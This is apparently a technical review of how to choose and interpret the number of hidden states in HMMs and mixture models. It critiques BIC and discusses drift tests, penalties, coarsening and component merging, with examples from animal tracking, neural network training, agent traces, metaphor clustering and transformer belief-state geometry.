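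The procedure is subjective, as Pohle and colleagues admit. The biologists expected three or four states, and that expectation helped rule out other numbers, so the result doesn't independently confirm it. The comparison with GPS error is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what anyone expected the animal to do. Researchers know much less about what phases to expect in a language model's activations, but they could measure something like GPS error by changing an irrelevant detail of a text, such as a person's name, and recording how far the activations move. If two states are closer together than that distance, giving them different meanings is hard to justify.

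### Gradual change cut into stages

All of these models assume that the process jumps between separate states. If it changes smoothly instead, an HMM will still divide it into states, and the result will pass many of the checks above.

Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025), in *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems*, simulated a particle that moves continuously while heat jostles it. In one simulation, the particle stayed in a single wide basin, so there was only one state to find, but BIC selected three. The fit looked convincing and seemed to show a short-lived intermediate state. A Bayesian method that estimates the number of states also found several. In another simulation, the particle moved between two basins. With frequent, noiseless measurements, BIC selected five states, the largest number tested.

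When they averaged neighbouring measurements or added noise, BIC eventually selected two states for the two basins. They warn against using this as a remedy, because an analyst who doesn't know the right answer could keep averaging until BIC selects the expected number.

A steady drift has no natural number of stages at all. Suppose a measurement rises in a straight line by ten times the standard deviation of its noise. An analyst cuts the series into consecutive stages, each with its own mean and variance, and counts each cut point as a parameter. Calculating the average gain from each further stage gives these choices:

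| Observations | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages with the lowest BIC | 4 | 9 | 18 |

The drift is the same in all three cases, but taking ten times as many measurements roughly doubles the number of stages, because more data justify a finer approximation of the slope.

### Stages of training

The clearest AI example is *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), a study of neural network training. Hu, Chen and colleagues trained networks on several tasks, usually 40 times each with different random seeds. At each checkpoint they calculated 14 summaries of the weights, such as their average size and spread. They fitted HMMs to these sequences and set aside 20% of the runs for validation. They chose K by BIC because simpler models are easier to interpret.

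For networks learning to classify CIFAR-100 images, BIC selected five states. All 40 runs passed through them in the same order, although they spent slightly different amounts of time in each. This consistency could arise without five distinct stages of training, because any way of cutting a steadily rising quantity into five pieces would give the same order in every run. Hu and colleagues describe the training as smooth, and two measures of the size of the weights increased at every change of state. Hu and colleagues also rescaled each measure within each run to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which makes smooth runs look even more alike.

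The number five also depends on the method. When Hu and colleagues fitted an HMM to only one of the 14 measures, BIC selected ten states. With k-means clustering, which ignores time, BIC selected 16, the maximum they allowed. BIC's penalty for extra parameters probably explains part of the difference between five and ten, because with unrestricted covariance matrices, a fifth state adds 127 parameters for 14 measures but only 10 for one measure. Still, if the five states were clearly separate stages, the results would ideally agree more closely.

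The states are more informative when runs take different paths. Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilise the image classifier, and its training runs then followed one of two paths. Runs on one path reached the accuracy threshold after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the other after about 7,300. The share of time spent in each state explained 90% of the variance in how long the runs took, compared with 9% for the stable version. Some of this is automatic, since a run that spends longer in a slow state will finish later. But the weights also moved in opposite directions on the two paths, which a single drift at different speeds can't explain. This supports the claim that there are two kinds of run, but it doesn't show that either path consists of separate stages.

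*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) applied the method to small language models trained on the same texts in four different orders. It used five states, following an earlier study of similar models. The four orders led to the same sequence of states and differed mainly in how long training stayed in each. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that changing the order of the texts doesn't create new phases. This is a reasonable claim about their five-state model, but a smooth process that runs at different speeds would give the same result.

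### Stages in drifting data

*Latent States in Neural Networks* fitted HMMs to classifiers trained on successive periods of data and checked BIC's choice more thoroughly. BIC selected 11 states for Reddit posts divided into 35 periods and 16 states for Yelp reviews divided into 56 periods, but the decoded Yelp sequence never visited one of its 16 states. The Reddit states cover about three periods each. The final Reddit model has 76 parameters fitted to 35 observations of three numbers each, so each state is estimated from very little data.

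For the Reddit posts, held-out likelihood levelled off at 10 or 11 states, in agreement with BIC, and for the Yelp reviews it was still rising slightly beyond 16. But each held-out sequence came from classifiers trained on the same periods of data with a different random seed, so it followed nearly the same path as the training sequences. Dividing that path finely would help predict the held-out sequence whether or not the path had real stages. Holding out later periods would be a different test, although the model would need some way to handle states it had not yet reached.

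A better test is whether the states predict something the HMM did not use. Classifiers worked better on data from other periods in the same state than on data from different states. For the Reddit posts, the difference in F1 (an accuracy score between 0 and 1) was 0.109. However, dividing the timeline into 11 blocks of equal length gave a difference of 0.104, about 95% as large. For Yelp, equal blocks gave a difference about 91% as large as the HMM states did.

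The study reports that the HMM's lead over equal blocks is statistically significant, but its test compares the HMM with groups of randomly scattered periods. Such groups have almost no advantage, so even a segmentation slightly worse than equal blocks would have passed. A fairer test would compare the HMM's boundaries with randomly placed ones, keeping every block continuous.

The study also compared pairs of periods that were equally far apart in time. Pairs within a state still had an advantage of 0.027 for the Reddit posts and 0.006 for Yelp. This is good evidence against drift at a constant speed, but it is compatible with drift that varies in speed, since an HMM tends to put its boundaries where the data change fastest. Abrupt changes are also plausible for the Reddit posts, because one category of misinformation was absent from the first 13 periods.

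### Testing stages against a drift

Comparing the boundaries before and after adding a state is a quick way to tell real stages from a steady drift. If there are four real stages, a fifth state should split one of them and leave the other boundaries roughly where they were. In a steady drift, going from four states to five moves every boundary, from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The table of decoded labels from the first check will show whether the boundaries moved.

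Looking for trends within each state also helps. In the drift example with 1,000 observations, each of the nine stages has about 111 observations, and the measurement rises by 1.1 noise standard deviations during a stage. The standard error of that rise is about 0.33, so the slope should be visible in most stages. If the process jumped between fixed levels, the states would show no consistent slope.

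*Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (2021), a review of models of brain activity, says that a good HMM should show fast transitions between its decoded states. However, the decoded probabilities can switch quickly even when the data change slowly, so a better check is to line up the original observations around each decoded boundary and average them across runs. A real jump should appear as a step if the boundaries are accurate, while a drift should appear as a ramp that continues on both sides.

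The most direct test is to compare the HMM with a smooth model. *How to build your latent Markov model* (2024) describes state-space models, which resemble HMMs but have a hidden state that can take any value, so it can change gradually. The analyst can fit one to the same training runs as the HMM and compare their likelihoods on whole held-out runs. The smooth model should be able to change speed, because an HMM that beat a straight line would only show that the change was uneven.

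The data may contain both abrupt and gradual changes. *ICON* (2016), a method for single-molecule measurements, adds a slow drift to an HMM whose number of states is not fixed in advance, because the original model allowed only abrupt transitions. If including a drift reduces the number of states from five to two, three of the original five were probably pieces of the drift. For agent traces, the analyst can let the frequency of each action change gradually over the run.

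The simulation check can also use a smooth model instead of the smaller HMM. For the CIFAR-100 runs, one could fit a smooth curve to the 14 measures, simulate 40 runs with realistic noise around it and choose K by BIC as before. If BIC again selected about five states and every simulated run passed through them in the same order, the original five states would not be evidence that training happens in stages.

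## Changing the model, the criterion or the grouping

When the checks show that a state makes up for structure missing from the model, the analyst can add that structure, change the selection criterion, or keep the fitted states and report some of them as one group. Each option replaces the choice of K with another that the data alone can't settle, such as a tolerance or a stopping point.

### Adding the missing structure

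When two states split one skewed group of observations, a single state with a skewed emission distribution can replace them, usually with far fewer parameters. In the ten-dimensional HMM discussed earlier, a fifth Gaussian state adds 73 parameters. A skew-normal distribution is a Gaussian with one extra parameter per dimension for skewness, so using it adds only 10 per state.

*Parametric modeling of cellular state transitions as measured with flow cytometry* sorts cells by their measured properties using skewed components, and argues that these remove the need for components that only model asymmetry. The method still merges overlapping components afterwards, because groups of cells can have other odd shapes. Cai and colleagues explain that this problem persists because one can always wonder whether a still more complex component distribution would stop the number of components from growing.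 A better emission distribution lowers the gain from a surplus state, so more data is needed before BIC favours adding one.

A richer model helps only if it captures structure that the simpler model missed. Van de Kerk and colleagues fitted hidden semi-Markov models, which allow flexible stay lengths, to hourly GPS positions from Florida panthers. For the panthers with the most data, BIC still favoured six states, the most they tried. The estimated stay lengths were close to geometric, which ordinary hidden Markov models already assume, so the extra flexibility corrected little.

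Li and Bolker (2017), in *Incorporating periodic variability in hidden Markov models for animal movement*, added the time of day to the model because panthers travel further at night. They reanalysed the four panthers with the most data, about 9,500 to 14,600 steps each, and let the probabilities of switching between states follow a 24-hour wave. This reduced the number of states chosen by BIC from six or more to four or five. The new models also reproduced the daily rhythm of movement, whereas models without the time of day predicted the same average step length at every hour.

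In their simulations, Li and Bolker generated data with two states and switching probabilities that varied over the day. Model selection picked two states in all 100 data sets when the models included the time of day, but in fewer than half when they did not. When Li and Bolker added GPS error to the same kind of data, it nearly always picked three states, even with the time of day included. Accounting for one missing feature therefore does not prevent another from inflating the count. This may be why model selection still picked four or five states for the real panthers, more than Li and Bolker could interpret.

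Some of the drop in K may also come from a heavier penalty, because the daily wave means each transition probability needs three parameters instead of one. For a panther with about 10,300 steps, a sixth state must raise the log-likelihood by about 150 to improve the BIC, compared with about 60 without the wave.

Dupont and colleagues found evidence of this effect in simulations with three true states. In one scenario, the mean of a state drifted slowly, independently of the time of day. With 5,000 steps per track, BIC chose three states in 1% of data sets. Adding the time of day to the model raised this to 100%, which they attribute to the larger penalty. With 12,000 steps per track, BIC chose three states in 47% of data sets when the model included the time of day. An analyst can test for this effect by shuffling the added variable, for example by giving each run the values from another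 run. If K falls just as much, the information in the variable isn't what improved the count.

One way to handle differences between individuals is to assume a few types of run, each with its own transition matrix. The fitted model weights the types by how well they explain each run. Two agents can then share an "editing" state but stay in it for different lengths of time. The analyst must also choose the number of types, as well as the number of states. With enough data, it is simpler to fit a separate model to each individual, as Li and Bolker did for the panthers.

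Studies of activations already use this kind of remedy when they replace an HMM with a switching linear model, but BIC still chose about seven states for some of the reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues studied. The segmentation model could also account for the source model, the position in the text and, for agents, whether the last test passed. Position needs care because, if planning always comes first, a model that lets the average activation vary with position may attribute a real planning state to position.

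### Penalising near-empty and near-duplicate states

ICL rewards clear assignments, but it can miss real states that overlap. Dupont and colleagues build two penalties into the fitting itself. The analyst starts with N states, deliberately too many, and maximises

$$\log L + C\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \pi_j - \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} p_\lambda(\mu_{j+1}-\mu_j).$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of time spent in state $j$, and the state means $\mu_j$ are in increasing order. The term with $C$ falls without limit as any share approaches zero, so a surplus state can't remain almost empty. It has to take observations from another state, which usually brings their means close together. The penalty $p_\lambda$ then pulls close means together until they are equal. The penalty rises steadily for gaps between means up to $\lambda$, levels off, and is flat beyond $3.7\lambda$, so it doesn't pull well-separated means together.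 The estimated number of states is the number of distinct means that remain.

Merged states must share a mean but can differ in spread and transition probabilities, so together they behave like one state with a more flexible emission distribution or more flexible stay lengths. This is probably why the method handles outliers well. A state with a large spread and the same mean as an ordinary state can cover the extreme values without adding to the state count.

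Dupont and colleagues compared the method with BIC on 100 data sets per scenario. The table shows the percentage of data sets in which each method found the three true states, first with 5,000 steps per track and then with 12,000.

| What the basic model left out | BIC | BIC with time of day | Double penalty | Double penalty with time of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
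| Outliers | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Individual differences in switching | 16 / 2 | 52 / 11 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Individual differences in one state's mean | 55 / 20 | 87 / 43 | 69 / 23 | 71 / 67 |
| Dependence within states | 1 / 0 | 100 / 47 | 76 / 21 | 99 / 85 |
| Switching that varies over the day | 100 / 100 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96 |

The double penalty does much better than BIC with outliers and with individual differences in switching. It does worse when the state means vary, because it treats different means as different states. In that case, its accuracy also falls as the sample grows. One reason may be that Dupont and colleagues choose $C$ and $\lambda$ with a score much like BIC, which brings back some of the dependence on sample size.

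The last row also shows that adding a variable can make BIC choose the wrong number of states. The true switching probabilities followed a wave, but the fitted models that included the time of day gave it a straight-line effect. At 12,000 steps, BIC was right in every data set without this variable and wrong in every data set with it. An extra state probably helped the straight-line effects imitate the wave.

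The comparison is somewhat easy for the double penalty, because no method could choose more than four states and the three true means were far apart (1, 3 and 5.5). The simulations therefore give little evidence about how often the penalty would merge two real states with similar means.

Dupont and colleagues also applied the method to hourly positions of eight narwhals over two months, allowing up to eight states. AIC selected eight states, BIC five and the double penalty two. In the two-state model, one state had slow, winding movement and the other had fast, directed movement, and the probability of staying in the same state from one step to the next was at least 0.81 for both. In the five-state model, most states were hard to interpret, and two had probabilities of staying of only 0.17 and 0.25.

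The method chose two states for the narwhals' movement both with and without distance to shore in the model. The paper presents this as strong evidence for two behaviours, but it is weaker than that because both versions use the same kind of penalty and the same tuning score. According to the paper, the slow state can include foraging, resting and socialising, so two states may be a good summary of the narwhals' movement without being a count of their behaviours.

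The method is slow. In the simulations, Dupont and colleagues tried 50 pairs of penalty weights on each of 1,200 data sets, so each version of the method needed 60,000 fits. Activations also have many dimensions, so the states' means have no natural order. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models* (Manole and Khalili, 2021) extends the penalty to vectors, and Dupont and colleagues use a version of this for the narwhals' step lengths and turning angles. For switching linear models, the penalty would have to compare the states' linear rules instead of their means.

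### Asking only that the model be close

BIC adds states in large samples because it counts even a tiny misfit as evidence for more states. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, instead assume that the model generated some ideal data and that the observed data are a slightly distorted version of those data. They then ask which parameters are plausible given that the two data sets are close, but not necessarily equal.

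"Close" means that the KL divergence between the two is below some limit. The limit is unknown, so it is given an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The result is approximately the weakened likelihood described earlier, in which the data never count as more than $\alpha$ observations.

The analyst can choose $\alpha$ by deciding how large a distortion to ignore. If two Gaussians have the same spread and their means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, their divergence is $\delta^2/2$. To ignore shifts of about 0.1 standard deviations, the analyst could set $\alpha$ to the reciprocal of that divergence, $2/0.1^2 = 200$. For activations, the name-changing test suggested earlier could supply $\delta$.

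Miller and Dunson fitted Gaussian mixtures to data from two skewed groups. The ordinary posterior favoured more components as the sample grew to 10,000, but the coarsened posterior with $\alpha = 100$ kept favouring two. They chose this value because a histogram of 100 observations shows two groups but doesn't show that the groups aren't Gaussian. For the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, values of $\alpha$ between about 100 and 500 gave mixtures that matched the three or four large groups in the histogram.

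Another test used a time series in which each value depended on the previous four, plus a small wave that the fitted models left out. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary posterior favoured models that used many more than four earlier values. The coarsened posterior put most of its probability on four for any $\alpha$ between 100 and 1,200. The result is encouraging for switching linear models, which also predict each observation from earlier ones. But the derivation covers only processes in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, which excludes HMMs because the whole past carries information about the current state. An analyst can still compute an HMM's likelihood with the forward algorithm and raise it to a power, but this goes beyond what Miller and Dunson derived.

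Coarsening is risky for rare states. With $\alpha = 1,000$, a fifth state in the ten-dimensional HMM has to improve the fit by about 0.25 nats per observation, even with a million activations. If the state covers 1% of the data, each of its observations has to contribute about 25 nats, so an analyst could easily miss a real failure loop.

Coarsening still requires a reasonable emission distribution. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) uses skewed components and adds coarsening because even skewed components rarely match the shape of real groups of cells and the samples are very large.

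The component-by-component tolerance $\rho$ of Li and Huggins avoids some of these problems, but the analyst still has to choose $\rho$. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* suggests two ways to do so. If similar data with known groups exist, the analyst can use the $\rho$ that best recovers those groups. Otherwise, the analyst can plot the misfit for each K as $\rho$ increases and take the first K that remains best over a wide range, but must judge how wide is wide enough.

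The paper tested the use of known groups on 12 sets of cell measurements that experts had sorted by hand. On the first six, nearly the same tolerance worked best for every set, whereas the best $\alpha$ for coarsening differed greatly between sets. On the other six, both methods had an average accuracy of 0.91 (1 is perfect), but the tolerance method took 2 hours and coarsening took 30. Looking for a bend in the curve of within-cluster distances is less principled, but it did better than either, with 0.95, mostly because of one data set.

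On 80 sets of gene-expression data from mouse cells, the tolerance method chose a median of two groups too many when it measured misfit by KL divergence, and one too few when it used a different distance. The proofs cover mixtures and matrix factorisation, in which the observations are independent. For an HMM, an analyst could similarly compare the observations in each state with that state's emission distribution. This would detect an emission distribution of the wrong shape but not errors in how long each state lasts.

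### Merging components after fitting

The last option is to keep the components BIC selects, since they describe the data well, but allow a group to contain more than one of them. In *Combining Mixture Components for Clustering*, Baudry, Raftery and colleagues (2010) choose the number of Gaussians by BIC and then combine the ones that overlap most.

Suppose 1,000 observations come from two groups. The first contains 600 observations from the skewed gamma distribution used earlier, which has a mean of 4. The other 400 come from a Gaussian with mean 13 and standard deviation 1. BIC chooses three Gaussians: the narrow and wide ones from the earlier example, which share the skewed group, and a third for the separate group. The method then works as follows:

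1. Calculate the probability that each observation belongs to each component. For an observation at 5, these are 0.57 for the narrow component, 0.43 for the wide one and almost zero for the third.
2. Measure the total uncertainty by the entropy, $-\sum_i \sum_k t_{ik} \log t_{ik}$, where $t_{ik}$ is the probability that observation $i$ belongs to component $k$. Here it is about 208 nats.
3. For each pair of components, add their two probabilities together, as if they were one cluster, and recalculate the entropy.
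4. Merge the pair that leaves the lowest entropy, and repeat until only one cluster remains.

| Pair merged first | Entropy left |
|---|---|
| Narrow and wide | 13 |
| Wide and separate group | 195 |
| Narrow and separate group | 208 |

The method merges the narrow and wide components, so the observation at 5 belongs to the merged cluster with a probability of nearly 1. This merge reduces the entropy by 195 nats. Merging the remaining two clusters would reduce it by only 13, so a plot of entropy against the number of clusters bends sharply at two.

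ICL would also choose two groups here, but it would describe the skewed group with one Gaussian, while merging keeps the two Gaussians that fit it better. Merging doesn't change the fitted distribution, so the likelihood can't help decide when to stop. Baudry and colleagues suggest looking for the bend, stopping at the number of clusters ICL selects, or judging each merge by what is known about the subject.

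In a simulation with six overlapping Gaussians that formed four visible groups, an automatic search for the bend chose four groups in 95 of 100 data sets. When the model was restricted to diagonal covariance matrices, as is common for activations, BIC chose ten components instead of six on the data set shown. Merging could still recover nearly the same four groups, but the automatic rule stopped at six, and the plot suggested either eight or four. The stopping point is therefore least clear when the components fit badly, which is when merging is most useful.

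Real data have the same difficulty. In blood cells from a patient with a transplant complication, BIC selected 12 components. Baudry and colleagues merged them into nine, which kept all six cell populations of interest. One more merge would have lost one. In cells from a patient without the complication, the automatic rule suggested six clusters, but the team kept merging down to three based on what they knew about the cells. *Stratification of adolescents across mental phenomena emphasizes the importance of transdiagnostic distress* found no distinct bend and merged none of its classes.

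The R function *mergenormals* implements several other merging rules, which Hennig published in 2010. One rule merges two components only if their combined density has a single peak. The narrow and wide components pass this test, because their combined density falls steadily after its peak near 3. A less strict version divides the lowest density between two peaks by the height of the lower peak, and merges the components if the ratio is above a cutoff. For the wide component and the separate group, the ratio is about 0.18. Other rules estimate how often one would assign an observation to the wrong component. About 32% of observations from the wide component would go to the narrow one, and about 2% to the separate group.

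These rules all agree on the example, but they may disagree on other data. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation has a single peak whenever their means are less than two standard deviations apart, so the single-peak rule would merge two real groups that are that close. The analyst has to decide whether a group means a peak in the density or a set of observations distinguishable from the rest.

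### Merging the states of an HMM

The method of Baudry and colleagues needs only membership probabilities, so an analyst can apply it to an HMM by using the probability of each state at each step, given the whole sequence. Because these probabilities take neighbouring steps into account, two states with similar observations can remain separate if the surrounding steps distinguish them. Rules that use only the emission distributions can't do this. The single-peak rule, for example, would merge the heavily overlapping states that Khalili and Leung distinguished using BIC in their simulations.

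After choosing the groups, the analyst needs transition probabilities between them. The probability of staying in a group $G$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in G} \pi_i \sum_{j \in G} \gamma_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in G} \pi_i},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of steps in state $i$ and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. Dupont and colleagues use a simple average over the merged states instead, which can be misleading if one state is much more common. Suppose a state that takes up 90% of a group's steps stays in the group with probability 0.9, and a rarer one does so with probability 0.2. The weighted value is 0.83 and the simple average is 0.55.

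Merging also keeps clones from distorting comparisons of persistence. In the searching-and-editing example, the observations don't show which editing clone the agent is in, so the entropy rule would merge the two, and persistence would return to its original value.

The merged groups don't always form a Markov chain. They do if all the states in a group have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other groups, as the narrow and wide states in the earlier movement example do. Two copies of a state in a row don't meet this condition. In the earlier example of such copies, the merged group has a 0.75 probability of staying. In a simple Markov chain with that value, 25% of stays would last one step, but in the fitted model none can. It is therefore better to use the full model for predictions and simulations, and the groups only for reporting.

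Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have used a form of merging on agent traces, and their simplified chains show that merging can hide an important step. Before merging two states, the analyst should read some of the steps that the full model separates most confidently.

Entropy-based merging won't remove the artificial stages of a gradual drift. In the earlier example with 1,000 observations and nine stages, the order of the observations leaves little doubt about which stage each belongs to, except near the boundaries. The entropy is already low before any merging, so no merge can lower it enough to be justified. Only a model that lets the measurement change gradually can remove those stages.

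## Testing what the states mean and reporting the number

After checking the fit, improving the model and merging overlapping components, an analyst still has to decide what kind of thing the remaining states are. "The agent has four states" can mean at least four things, and each meaning needs its own test.

| Sense of "state" | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Adding this state improves the description of the data | Likelihood on held-out documents or runs |
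| Dense region | Many observations lie here, and few lie between here and the next region | A gap that remains on new data and under other settings |
| Recognisable category | People can tell this kind of step from the others | Blind labelling of new examples |
| Variable in the system | The system's later behaviour depends on this state | Changing the activations and measuring the effect |

These senses can give different numbers for the same data. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) gives an example with five Gaussian components. Two of them have the same centre and differ only in their covariance matrices, so the density has four peaks. Two of those peaks have only a shallow dip between them, so a suitable density cutoff gives three dense regions. The counts of five components, four peaks and three dense regions are all correct, and more data would not make them agree.

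Some states that improve the fit aren't dense regions. For example, a coding agent's reads look the same during searching and editing, but an HMM can tell them apart. People can also recognise categories that don't form clusters. Hennig points out that men and women may give much the same answers to an attitude survey.

To look for a gap between two states, the analyst can project observations onto the line between the two centres and see whether the histogram dips in the middle. This needs new observations that weren't used to choose the line, because in many dimensions a line chosen on the same data can show a gap by chance. Hennig notes that for any distribution with four peaks, there are others with many more peaks that are too similar for data to tell apart. Data can therefore support "at least four dense regions", but not "exactly four".

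### Metaphors about time

A dispute about the creativity of language models provides numerical examples of the first three senses. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", because different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. In their main example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

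Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models, which gave 750 answers. They also reanalysed 2,150 answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They converted each answer to an embedding, a vector meant to represent its content, and counted clusters in three ways:

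- A mixture model for vectors of equal length, with K chosen by BIC, counts components.
- HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds crowded regions and sets aside the points between them, counts dense regions.
- The eigengap method links each answer to its 20 nearest neighbours and counts groups with few links between them.

The language model Claude Fable 5 read the answers and recorded what each one compared time to, without using the embeddings.

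| What the number measures | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Components chosen by BIC, 128 dimensions | 31 | 42 |
| Dense regions (HDBSCAN) | 11 | 5 |
| Weakly linked groups (eigengap) | 14 | 4 |
| Different comparisons in the text | 37 | 144 |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Share of answers with a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Share of answers with a weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

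Schaeffer and colleagues also asked for metaphors about eleven other topics, such as love and food. Across all twelve topics, BIC chose between 22 and 41 components in 128 dimensions, and between 20 and 52 in 256. They count this as evidence against two clusters, though they warn that BIC can choose too many components in high dimensions. The evidence is weak, because BIC would also reject K = 2 if there were two real clusters whose shapes differed slightly from what the model assumes.

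The number of components BIC chooses also depends on the sample size. When Schaeffer and colleagues cut the original answers down to 750 from 15 models, BIC chose 16 to 18 components instead of 42. Having fewer models may explain part of the drop, but BIC's penalty should also lower the count when there are fewer answers. In 128 dimensions, an extra component adds 129 parameters, so it must improve the fit by 0.57 nats per answer with 750 answers, but by only 0.23 with 2,150. On a set of 650 answers, they describe 32, 66 and 67 components as nearly tied because their BIC values were within 1,200 points of each other. A difference of 10 points usually counts as very strong evidence, so if 1,200 is a near-tie, the exact K means very little.

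The number of dense regions HDBSCAN finds depends on the minimum group size. The median over the twelve topics fell from 32.5 regions with a minimum of 5 answers to 4 with a minimum of 50. On the original answers, a minimum of 50 gave two regions.

The labels are better evidence here, because Jiang and colleagues made a claim about the content of the answers. One comparison dominates, and weaving is a small part of the long tail. Much of the tail comes from five models that often replied with a list of metaphors. Among the 617 new answers with a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons (the same formula as for states) is 1.86. The river accounts for 85.1% of these answers and the next comparison for 5.2%, so 1.86 should not be read as two clusters. An effective number is therefore worth reporting only with the shares.

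Labels don't give a unique number either. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a coarser reading would merge "ocean" and "tide" into "river", and a finer one would split "river". The river answers in the new set contained 49 different points about time. Some of BIC's 31 components may correspond to such points and others to the writing styles of particular models. A table of components against comparisons and models would help distinguish the two kinds of component.

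### Two hidden states and many beliefs

The number of variables or states inside a system is harder to count, because a system can track K states without having K distinct internal configurations. Suppose a language model reads the trace of the searching-and-editing agent and predicts each next step. It never observes whether the agent is searching or editing, so the best it can do is compute the probability of each and update both probabilities after every step. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state, which doesn't imply awareness.

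If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after the symbol $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of producing $x$ and moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one. A version of this calculation for the invented agent gives the following beliefs.

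| Steps so far | Probability that the agent is editing |
|---|---|
| Read, read, read | 0.04 |
| Read | 0.12 |
| Write, read, read | 0.14 |
| Write, read | 0.38 |
| Many reads, then a write | 0.62 |
| Write | 0.85 |
| Write, test | 0.90 |
| Write, write | 0.96 |

The process has two hidden states, but the probability takes many values. If the activations encode this probability as a position along a line, a clustering algorithm could divide the line into two, three or ten groups. With more data, BIC could select more groups, as with a steady drift.

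Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found this kind of representation in small transformers. They trained one on sequences from Mess3, an HMM with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the hidden state is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The best possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal there, and a linear map from the 64-dimensional activations to the triangle reproduced it. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation and fitted the map again, every point landed near the centre, so the fitting had not simply forced the data into the expected shape.

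Their other process, which produces two random bits and then a third that depends on them, has five hidden states but 36 distinct beliefs. The activations from all layers combined reflected the distances between these beliefs well (R² of 0.95). The next-symbol probabilities explained the distances much less well (0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that did not affect its immediate prediction. A perfect clustering of these activations would find 36 groups. Mess3 has infinitely many beliefs, so no finite number of groups would be correct for it.

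K affects the geometry, because beliefs about K states fill at most K − 1 dimensions. Shai and colleagues expect a model with the lowest possible loss to need as many dimensions as there are states in the smallest process that could generate the data. Natural language would require more dimensions than are available, so they expect any such representation to be compressed.

Later work found similar geometry in ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs that the models had not been trained on. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs gave very low values. Replacing the belief at the last ten positions moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implies.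 Balcells and colleagues chose HMMs that these models predict well, so the result may not hold for other HMMs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution on smooth, curved surfaces.

This doesn't necessarily mean that every model tracks hidden states. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state HMM and found that the transformer closely matched a linear rule applied to the last eight symbols. Such a network can predict well without a variable for the state. In larger models, they could decode some information from early layers that later computation bypassed, so decoding a variable doesn't show that the model uses it.

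### A process with four known states

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested decoding, transitions and use separately on a process whose true states were known. X trained two-layer transformers on sequences from an HMM with four hidden states and six symbols. All three conditions used the same transition matrix, but the symbols emitted by different states overlapped a little in the easy condition, more in the medium one and almost completely in the hard one. Each condition had five training runs.

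X divided the activations into four clusters with K-means, matched the clusters to the hidden states on one part of the data and tested them on another. It also used two interventions, donor swaps and state forcing. A donor swap replaces an activation in one sequence with a donor activation from another. If the model uses the distinctions between clusters, a donor from a different cluster should change the output more than a donor from the same cluster. State forcing replaces the original activation with a cluster's average activation, which should move the output towards the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state.

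| Measurement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state guessed correctly by an ideal observer | 56% | 52% | 38% |
| Hidden state matched by the cluster | 49% | 43% | 29% |
| Error in transition matrix, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Error in transition matrix, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Error in transition matrix, shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
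| Extra effect of a donor from another cluster | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Distance from target output, no intervention | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Distance after forcing the right state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Distance after forcing a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

(All values except the percentages are KL divergences or differences between them, in nats.)

The untrained network is the most useful control. In the easy condition, its clusters recovered the transition matrix almost as well as the trained network's did, because recent symbols reveal a lot about the state in that condition and even random weights carry information about those symbols. Shuffling alone would not have revealed this, since it only rules out states unrelated to the order of the data. Similarly, a linear probe on the trained network recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.925 in the easy condition,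 but a probe on the untrained network had nearly the same error.

The medium condition gives better evidence of learning. Training improved the recovered transitions in all five runs, and both interventions had the expected effect. But the clusters do not behave exactly like hidden states. In the easy condition, the last two clusters predicted the next one slightly better than the last cluster alone did, by 0.011 nats. This would happen if each cluster combined several beliefs.

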